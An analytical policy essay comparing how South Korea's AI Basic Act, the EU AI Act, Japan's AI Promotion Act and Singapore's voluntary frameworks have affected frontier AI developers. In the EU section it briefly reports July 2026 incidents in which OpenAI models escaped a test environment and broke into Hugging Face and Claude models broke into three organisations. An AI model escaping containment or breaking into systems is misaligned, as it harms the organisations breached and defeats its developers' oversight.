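Industry's clearest response was lobbying, which began well before the Act took effect. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called the compute threshold a blunt obligation and criticised the reporting burden. The American technology association CCIA (2025) objected to the draft decree's rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. BSA sent the ministry four submissions between March 2025 and August 2026.

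Pressure from the US government is harder to find. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching in Korea, as it would for any foreign regulation. The Korean law has not yet become a burden, so it has not really tested Leicht's argument that developers can call on Washington to stop burdensome foreign rules.

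No developer is known to have altered a model, delayed a release or withheld a service because of the Act. The scare over access to AI in the summer of 2026 came from a US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of South Korea's AI strategy council, responded that the country must keep building its own AI, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*.

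The practices Article 32 describes were also not new to the leading developers. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, seven months before the Assembly passed the Act, several had promised to publish safety frameworks. If the ministry does declare a model covered, the developer could probably send it much of the assessment it already prepares for California. Coverage would still strengthen the developer's obligations, since a company can drop a voluntary framework more easily than a legal duty, but it would be hard to show that coverage made any model safer.

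### What can the Korean AI Safety Institute see?

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute, and Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described its first two years to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI Risk Is Only Beginning*. The institute has tested models from the government's programme to build Korean foundation models. It also helped check AI that the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body. The director named no foreign frontier model among those tested.

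The institute's director listed access to models before release as an unsolved problem. Companies don't grant access just because the institute wants to test something, the director said, so it has to improve its testing skills and also win access "through diplomacy and institutions". The institute would hardly need diplomacy if the Act gave it a usable right to that access. Article 30 doesn't provide one, since it appears to support evaluation without requiring it.

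The institute can't approve or stop a release either. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

The institute can offer foreign developers safety findings in Korean, which can differ from the results for the same model in English. A developer that has tested mainly in English might want to know about a safeguard that fails in Korean, and could then fix it for Korean speakers worldwide. This is probably the institute's best way to change a frontier model. It relies on the developer's interest in the results, as it would under a permissive system, and the Act adds little.

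### Has anyone copied the Korean law?

Haggard and McKinney make the strongest case that South Korea's rules will spread. They argue that every frontier developer serves Korean users and so falls under the law, and that South Korea and Japan are building working models of AI governance while the United States and the European Union step back. Korean companies also make most of the advanced memory chips used in AI training, which Haggard and McKinney think gives Korean standards more weight.

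The argument about reach is right about labels and representatives, but it overstates the safety duty, which the government said in January applied to nobody. The evidence so far also suggests that South Korea has taken more ideas from other countries than it has passed on. The ministry took American rules into account when it set its threshold. *Guide to the GPAI Code of Practice*, by Choi, Song and colleagues at the safety institute, translates and annotates the EU's rulebook for Korean readers. The institute's director hopes that foreign authorities will one day agree to accept Korean test results, so that companies needn't repeat similar tests in each country.

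In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the Act a reference case for regulation elsewhere, the Act's most public praise from a large American technology company, according to Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS Calls Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference for Global Regulation*. The Act attracted attention because South Korea had spent the first year on guidance instead of punishment.

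## Does the EU show that strict law works when the market is larger?

South Korea's law may have changed so little because strict rules don't change what frontier developers do, or because the country is too small for its rules to matter to them. The EU helps to tell these explanations apart because it also has a binding law on advanced models, but its market has about 450 million people, against South Korea's 52 million. The comparison is rough, because EU law also covers more models, describes the duties in more detail and allows far larger fines. A better result in the EU could be due to its larger market or to any of these legal differences, and a smaller country could copy only the legal differences.

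### What does EU law require of frontier developers?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models above the EU's compute threshold, which is lower than South Korea's, and a developer that disagrees must argue that its model doesn't pose this risk. The Commission can also add models because of their abilities or number of users.

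Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on it
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders

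Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which fills in the detail of the EU's law. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale.

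The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere also signed, although its home country, Canada, has no AI law. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was also the last major American developer resisting review by the US government.

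Most of the main frontier developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, though they never signed Canada's voluntary code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The binding law behind the Code probably explains much of the difference, though the larger market must have helped.

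### What can the Commission do to a developer that refuses?

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several large developers appeared slow to make the required disclosures. The EU's large market apparently did not secure full compliance while nobody could impose a penalty.

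Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model. It can commission independent evaluations, including of the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, nearly 15,000 times the Korean fine. The Commission can impose this fine on a developer for withholding documents or access, without first proving that its model is dangerous.

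Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to models, as a permissive government would. OpenAI offered it access to a new model. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos, and was under pressure to open that model to EU institutions too. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesman promising to obtain access after August "if needed". There is no public sign that the Commission has since used its powers to evaluate a model.

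The AI Office has few people to enforce the law. The Next Web counted 36 in the enforcing unit in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 more. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail.

### What have developers done differently?

As enforcement approached, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its practices, because a company can match its existing practices to a rulebook without changing them.

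Harmful manipulation is a more plausible example of European influence. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. The final Code, published in July, required signatories to assess manipulation. In September Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which applies to its models everywhere. The timing fits, but Google's researchers had been studying manipulation before the Code existed, so the company might have added it anyway.

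Incidents in July 2026 tested the EU AI Act's reporting duty. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to Euronext, EU officials said both companies told them before telling the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that it may not cover future incidents. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so the companies may also have reported the incidents to keep its trust.

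In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the break-ins voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The companies replied. This is the clearest case so far of the law adding to voluntary cooperation, because the office could insist on answers when the voluntary documents fell short. It is not public whether the office learned much more from the replies.

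Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined a frontier developer under the Act or ordered one to change a model.

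### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The investigations may depend on this question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary for *Internet Law Review*, argues that this leaves a gap at the stage where the summer's incidents happened, because the Act's duties apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI found in its technical report that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

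Other lawyers think the Act reaches further. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may cover models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use. It treats the research exception as an especially complicated objection.

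The Commission's guidance only partly supports its case. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that when a company puts a system containing its own model into service, the model normally counts as on the market. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses an unreleased frontier model to write its own code could therefore owe the full set of duties, but one that is only testing the model could argue that it hasn't put anything into service.

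Article 55 gives the Commission another argument, because it requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. On that reading, a company that already sells a frontier model could breach the Act by failing to contain its tests properly. People familiar with the Commission's thinking also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The developers' best reply is that this wording applies only to models the Act covers, and the Act's definition excludes the models in question. Judges may have to decide, and if they side with the developers, the strictest AI law in force will have little power over models before release, when safety testing is most useful.

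### Has the EU held firm under pressure?

More than 40 large companies had asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. The EU postponed part of it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission said it proposed the changes because of difficulties that companies and others had raised in consultations during 2025.

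The package that loosened the EU's law also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. More importantly for frontier safety, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the planned date.

Leicht's criticism that the EU keeps delaying enforcement is therefore fair for much of the Act, but not for its rules on frontier developers. The prediction that the EU would retreat once a rule became a real burden is still untested, because answering letters is a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size. A large fine, or an order to restrict a model, would test it.

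### Could American state laws explain the same behavior?

Frontier developers also face laws at home, and two more states are about to join California. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

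These laws make it hard to credit the EU with safety frameworks, because developers promised them in 2024 and several governments now require them. The case for EU influence is stronger on manipulation, because California's law doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk and the governor signed that law a week after Google changed its framework.

State law also doesn't easily explain the early warnings to Brussels. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known death or injury, so it probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable loss of control. The EU's reporting duty is also older than California's. In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

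The states may have more influence than the EU over what happens inside the laboratory. Zhang points out that California counts computation used for retraining towards its threshold, and that development itself triggers regulation under the Illinois law. Most disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but California also requires risk assessments of internal use, and Illinois auditors will review companies' practices every year. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues summarise.

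### What can a smaller country learn from the EU?

So far, the EU has mostly obtained information: reports on models, early notice of incidents and answers to formal questions. Providing this costs a developer little, and a mid-sized country could plausibly compel it too if its fine exceeded the cost of the paperwork. South Korea's fine does not exceed that cost. The EU's experience also suggests writing detailed rules early, because developers had a Code to sign a year before anyone could punish them, while Korean officials are still drafting their detailed rules.

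A smaller country that copied the EU's fine would not gain the same influence over developers. Suppose the developer with $10 billion in revenue makes a fifth of it in the EU and a hundredth in a smaller country. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $300 million in either place. That is 15 percent of a year's sales in the EU but three years' sales in the smaller country, so the developer would rather leave than pay. The EU's example therefore can't show that a country like South Korea could force a developer to change a model, and the EU itself hasn't yet publicly done so.

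Aligning with EU rules is more promising. A smaller country could let a developer comply with its law by submitting the model report it already writes for the AI Office. The country would have to get the report from the developer, because the Act requires the AI Office to keep such material confidential. South Korea would also need to lower its threshold to the European one and drop its two extra conditions. The government would gain regular information and a legal basis for asking questions after an incident, but no say in what the report must contain.

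A country that aligns its law with the EU's also copies the gaps. If judges decide that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, a country that had copied the European definition wouldn't cover them either. It would do better to combine the EU Code's reporting rules with Illinois's trigger for them, so that the duties begin while a model is still in development.

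## What has Japan gained from an AI law without penalties?

Japan's AI law has no duty to test models and no fines, whereas South Korea and the EU both impose duties on model developers and let an authority punish breaches. Japan's parliament, the Diet, approved the law on 28 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, and the last parts took effect that September. Its official title begins *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), but lawyers usually call it the AI Promotion Act.

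The Act's aims are mostly economic. Article 3 commits Japan to keeping the ability to develop AI at home and to making its AI industry more competitive. It also states that misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency in response. The Act does not single out frontier models. It defines AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, which covers spam filters as well as chatbots.

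### What can the government ask of a developer?

Under Article 7, a company that builds AI products or uses AI in its business "must cooperate" with government measures. The Act doesn't define cooperation or penalise refusal. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study how people develop and use AI, analyse cases where misuse has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

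The Japanese government can investigate but can't compel answers. The Act creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister. It can request documents from ministries and public bodies and, if it has a particular need, ask private companies to cooperate. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary answers fell short, the EU's AI Office could send formal requests, whereas a Japanese official could only ask again.

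The Japanese Act has no duty to report incidents, although Haggard and McKinney credit both it and the Korean statute with addressing incident reporting. Article 16 comes closest, and so far officials seem to intend it for cases of misuse. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute offers technical support for Article 16 inquiries and gives deepfakes and copyright infringement as examples.

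The Act also does not mention foreign companies. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, debate in the Diet made clear that it should apply to them. Because the Act has no penalties, this has little legal effect, but it gives a ministry a reason to contact those companies.

Most of the policy is in a plan that Article 18 requires the cabinet to adopt. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), from December of that year, aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The cabinet replaced it less than seven months later. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to the growing threat of cyberattacks and to advances such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The new plan calls for working with foreign agencies and AI developers to improve Japan's defences.

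Japan's speed is an advantage of the permissive approach, since Korean officials spent the same months drafting notices for a law that had already passed. But Japan's Basic Plan directs ministries, so a developer in California can ignore it.

Japan doesn't object to penalties in principle. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) describes a new privacy law that lets companies pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The law penalises companies that break these conditions. The government had something to offer companies in return for accepting the conditions, but it has nothing to offer developers in return for testing their models for dangerous abilities.

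### Does Japanese guidance reach foreign developers?

The expert who told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey" mainly cited the screening of telecoms suppliers on national-security grounds. The government's guidance named no company, but everyone understood which supplier it meant. The pressure comes through government contracts, so it should be strongest on companies that need something from the Japanese state.

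Japan's general guidance for AI developers is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries updated in March 2026. The guidelines recommend that developers, providers and users recognise AI risks and act on them voluntarily. No frontier developer is known to have changed a model to follow them.

Government purchasing has more force. Japan had a guideline on buying and using generative AI by mid-2025 (EU-Japan Centre, *Japanese policy and regulatory developments July 2025*, 2025). Schwab and colleagues describe the 2026 version, which uses check sheets. A supplier has to meet testing and conformity requirements, and officials verify the system before release and again after a major model update. The repeat check suits AI unusually well because a developer can replace the model inside a product that a ministry has already approved.

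The requirements apply only to companies that sell to the government. Officials can't order a change to a model, but they can decline to buy it. The strength of that threat depends on the size of the contract. The government's own generative AI service, GENAI, is available to 180,000 employees. At an illustrative price of $20 a month for each of them, the government would spend about $43 million a year. That is less than half a percent of revenue for the hypothetical developer with $10 billion, but about 2,000 times South Korea's maximum fine, though lost sales are not the same as lost profit.

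Several things weaken this leverage over a frontier developer. The second Basic Plan calls for GENAI to avoid relying on any one supplier or model and to make active use of Japanese models, so no single developer would receive the whole sum, though this policy also makes the threat to switch more credible. When a ministry buys through a cloud company or a Japanese contractor, that company may fill in the check sheet instead of the developer. A ministry buying an office assistant also has no obvious reason to ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

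### What did the Hiroshima Process get developers to do?

Japan's best-known contribution to AI safety came before the Act. In 2023 Japan chaired the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, and the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit that May. By December the members had agreed on principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code lists eleven actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

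At first nobody could tell whether companies were following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor compliance. In response, the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. Companies answer questions, 39 in the original version, about topics such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them.

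Thirteen companies, seven Japanese and six American, promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen filed a report, although Amazon filed six months after the April deadline. The OECD list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026 up to 19 November. The table compares the record of the main Western developers with their response to the EU's Code of Practice.

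| Developer | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Signed |
| Amazon | Yes | Not yet | Signed |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | No | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | No | No | Refused |

Nearly the same companies took part in the EU Code and the Hiroshima framework, which suggests that a developer's general attitude to such commitments matters more than who asks for them. The two differ at the bottom of the table. The EU, whose Code is backed by a binding law, obtained a safety commitment from xAI, and the law applies to Meta even without a commitment. xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers haven't reported under the Hiroshima framework.

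The increase in reports came from organisations other than frontier developers. Version 2.0 of the framework, released in May 2026, invites reports from a wider range of organisations, and the 2026 list includes ten from France, among them the Paris transport operator RATP. A South Korean preparatory school filed reports in both years.

Even Japanese companies don't treat the framework as mandatory. SoftBank and Preferred Networks submitted reports in 2025 but so far have not done so in 2026. The OECD only encourages annual updates, so the missing reports are weak evidence about the interviewee's claim.

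### How much do the reports reveal?

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest review in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so readers could rarely compare two companies directly.

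Most organisations didn't separate what they were already doing from what they planned. They described red-teaming but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some large model developers relied on their published policies and were vague about how these work in practice. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how.

The OECD's own assessment was more favorable. Announcing its analysis of the first reports, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this conclusion on what companies reported, which nobody had verified. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, calls Version 2.0 an improvement and argues that reporting frameworks should require companies to link each safety measure to the risk it addresses.

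Companies may resist that kind of detail. Bogen and colleagues write that researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. A ranking would have put some pressure on the weakest developers.

The clearest sign that the framework changed behavior is modest. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, many companies told interviewers that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. Such coordination might help a company handle an incident, but it is a much smaller change than altering a model.

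### What has Japan's safety institute obtained?

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, earlier than South Korea did. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical bodies take part. As of March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at the UK's AISI. The first Basic Plan called for immediately doubling the Japanese institute's staff. In its report, the institute attributes its small staff to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay.

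Japan's AI Safety Institute has mostly produced guides, including one on what to evaluate and another on red-teaming, along with a free testing tool that companies can adapt. These help Japanese businesses that build on other companies' models.

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. They agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of models, according to the institute's *MOC Signed with Anthropic* (2025). The institute's *MOC Signed with OpenAI* (2026) describes a looser agreement from May 2026, under which the two will "explore opportunities" for cooperation on evaluation and cybersecurity, share insights and keep talking. Neither published summary mentions access to a model, a test by the institute or a timetable.

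Haggard and McKinney wrote in August 2026 that the Japan AI Safety Institute now evaluates frontier models. In its March report, the institute said it would start building an environment for third-party evaluation, which would lead to testing frontier models for misuse. It may have moved quickly since then, but its July presentation (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) still described a supporting role and listed guides as its main output. No pre-release evaluation of a named frontier model is public. Japanese banks got access to Claude Mythos in 2026 as customers, which gives the government no part in testing.

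The institute's structure could also discourage developers from sharing unreleased models. Its member organisations have different rules and systems for handling information, and a developer would want to know exactly who could see its model. The institute reports that its layered management makes quick responses difficult.

### Did the permissive law bring these gains?

Japan has had the most success in spreading its approach abroad. Most of the leading American developers have reported under a process it started, and 57 countries have joined a group that supports the process. Those countries endorse its principles, which is a much weaker commitment than copying a law. On access, Japan has only agreements to talk. There is no public case of a developer changing a model because of Japan's influence, and the only obligations with practical force are the conditions on sales to the government.

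The Act can't have caused the Hiroshima Process, which began two years earlier. Japan's longer habit of relying on guidance may have helped. Hagemann, in *From Soft Law to Soft Power*, traces that habit through the AI governance guidelines that the economy ministry published in 2021, and a government with that record was well placed to sponsor a voluntary code. But France, Germany and Italy endorsed the same code while the EU was finishing the AI Act, so a country didn't need permissive rules at home to support it. Japan's G7 seat, and the luck of holding the presidency in the year after ChatGPT appeared, explain more. South Korea and Singapore, which aren't G7 members, didn't have that opportunity.

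Market size better explains the memoranda. Anthropic signed its agreement the week it opened its Tokyo office, its first in the Asia-Pacific region. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls Japan "a vital hub for growing our business" in *Opening our Tokyo office*.

South Korea then got much the same with a binding law. The day after Anthropic opened its Seoul office in 2026, the science ministry signed a memorandum with the company, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the Korean institute on safety evaluations of models and AI agents, which, as written, comes closer to testing than either Japanese agreement. The comparison is limited because South Korea had suspended its fines and its safety duty covered no known model. It shows that a lightly enforced law doesn't deter developers,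 but not what a demanding one would do.

Japan could test stricter rules at less risk than the others. It has the largest economy of the five, and its companies dominate the supply of silicon wafers for chips, which Haggard and McKinney count as a source of influence. The Act also requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and take any measures found necessary, so ministers could propose a duty to report incidents or submit models for testing without abandoning the current law.

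## What has Singapore gained by offering tests and agreements in place of law?

Japan has a general AI law, though nobody can be fined under it. Singapore has none, and instead offers companies guidance, free testing software and signed agreements. VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation* reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's view in May 2026 that AI regulation has to balance safety and innovation.

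The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), writes most of the guidance. According to MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's safety institute.

### What do the frameworks and testing tools cover?

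IMDA has written three Model AI Governance Frameworks. The first, from 2019, advises companies that use AI to make decisions, for example on when a person should check the result. The second, from 2024, covers nine subjects in generative AI, including outside testing, incident reporting and tracing where content came from. According to the law firm White & Case, the draft of the 2024 framework recommended proportionate incident reporting and cited the EU's AI Act as a possible reference point, so Singapore was drawing on a strict law despite its own permissive approach.

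The third framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and which systems it can access, and to name the people responsible for it. In October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, the government was already reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

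IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022 and made it open-source a year later. A company uses it to run technical tests on its own system, checking, for example, whether the system treats groups of people equally and whether small changes to the input disrupt its results. The company also answers questions about its procedures and attaches documents as evidence. The software then produces a report, with no pass mark, and the company decides who sees it. IMDA built the original tests for systems that sort or predict, such as a credit-scoring model, and added a separate tool for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

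The Starter Kit covers applications built on a language model, such as a bank's chatbot. The 2025 draft set out tests for four common problems: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and users who trick the application into breaking its rules. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched specialist testing firms with organisations deploying generative AI (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, 2025).

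All of this is useful to the bank but has little effect on the company that trained the model. A bank that finds a leak can rewrite its instructions to the chatbot or add a filter without telling the developer. The four problems are also not among the dangers that frontier safety testing looks for, such as help with building weapons.

Singapore's binding rules on AI are narrow. In 2024 White & Case found no law that regulated AI directly, though some, such as the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act, affected particular uses. Later that year parliament banned realistic fake footage of candidates during elections, and in 2025 it created a commission that can act for victims of online abuse, including deepfakes. These laws apply to people who post content and the platforms that carry it. In October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, which again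 suggests a focus on how people use AI more than on how developers train it (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

### What did Microsoft and Anthropic agree to?

IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws. The two will develop ways to test models, including how safely they behave in different languages, and will share research and best practices (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

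The agreement covers early access to frontier models only as a subject for study. TechNode Global reports that the two sides will explore a framework for how governments and infrastructure operators could get access for purposes such as safety testing, and will write a white paper on what governments need and what developers would have to consider. The published terms do not commit Microsoft to hand over a model.

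Microsoft is also an odd partner for this purpose. IMDA conceded to Lee that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though it trains its own models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service. Microsoft presumably can't show Singapore an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model without that company's consent.

Anthropic signed its memorandum with MDDI on 14 October 2026, the day it opened a Singapore office. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans technical exchanges with Singapore's safety and testing bodies on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered training in AI skills and data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude.

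Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, told reporters the same day that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). He added that any organisation, in Singapore or elsewhere, could apply to the company's programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Japan's agreements don't mention early access, so outsiders can only infer that its government gets none, whereas Anthropic has confirmed this for Singapore.

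Anthropic has signed similar memoranda with other governments in the region, including Australia's (GovTech Review, *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research*, 2026) and South Korea's (Digital Watch, *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*).

| Country | When | What Anthropic agreed to do on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | October 2025 | Exchange information and best practices on evaluating models |
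| Australia | Around 1 April 2026 | Share findings on new abilities and risks; take part in joint safety and security evaluations |
| South Korea | June 2026 | Cooperate on evaluating models and agents, including in Korean; share information on cyber threats |
| Singapore | October 2026 | Hold technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response |

Singapore's terms look slightly weaker than Australia's or South Korea's, since exchanging views on evaluation is a smaller commitment than evaluating a model together. Such documents are loosely worded, so I wouldn't make much of the difference. But Singapore began publishing AI guidance in 2019 and had also produced tools, and there is no sign that this work earned it better terms.

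Singapore's other 2026 agreements with frontier developers were mostly about using AI. OpenAI's May agreement includes a promise of more than S$300 million for an applied AI lab and related work (MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*). Google's agreement, also from May, is mainly about deployment.

### What came of the Singapore Consensus?

Singapore's best-known contribution to frontier safety is a research agenda. In April 2025 the government invited AI experts to a safety conference while the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main research meetings, was being held in Singapore. Many of the relevant researchers were already there, because that meeting had drawn some 8,500 people (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*).

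The result was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, credits it to more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, as did academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Few other events had brought American developers and Chinese institutions together to write a document on safety.

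The Consensus sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. It compares AI to aviation, where rival manufacturers still share safety information. It leaves out policy. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, considers this a gap because what people mean by "safety" and "risk" depends on their politics and culture, and those definitions determine the aims of the technical work.

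Yang is right that the omission limits the document, but it probably also made the document possible. An American developer and a Chinese state laboratory can agree that better ways to detect deception in models would be useful without agreeing on who should regulate those models.

The Consensus has had little documented effect. Governments at a roundtable in Singapore acknowledged it as an important basis for future conversations, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*. There is no public case of a developer moving money or staff to a research problem because the Consensus listed it, though such a shift would be hard to detect because many participants were already working on the problems they listed.

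### Could countries share AI incidents the way aviation does?

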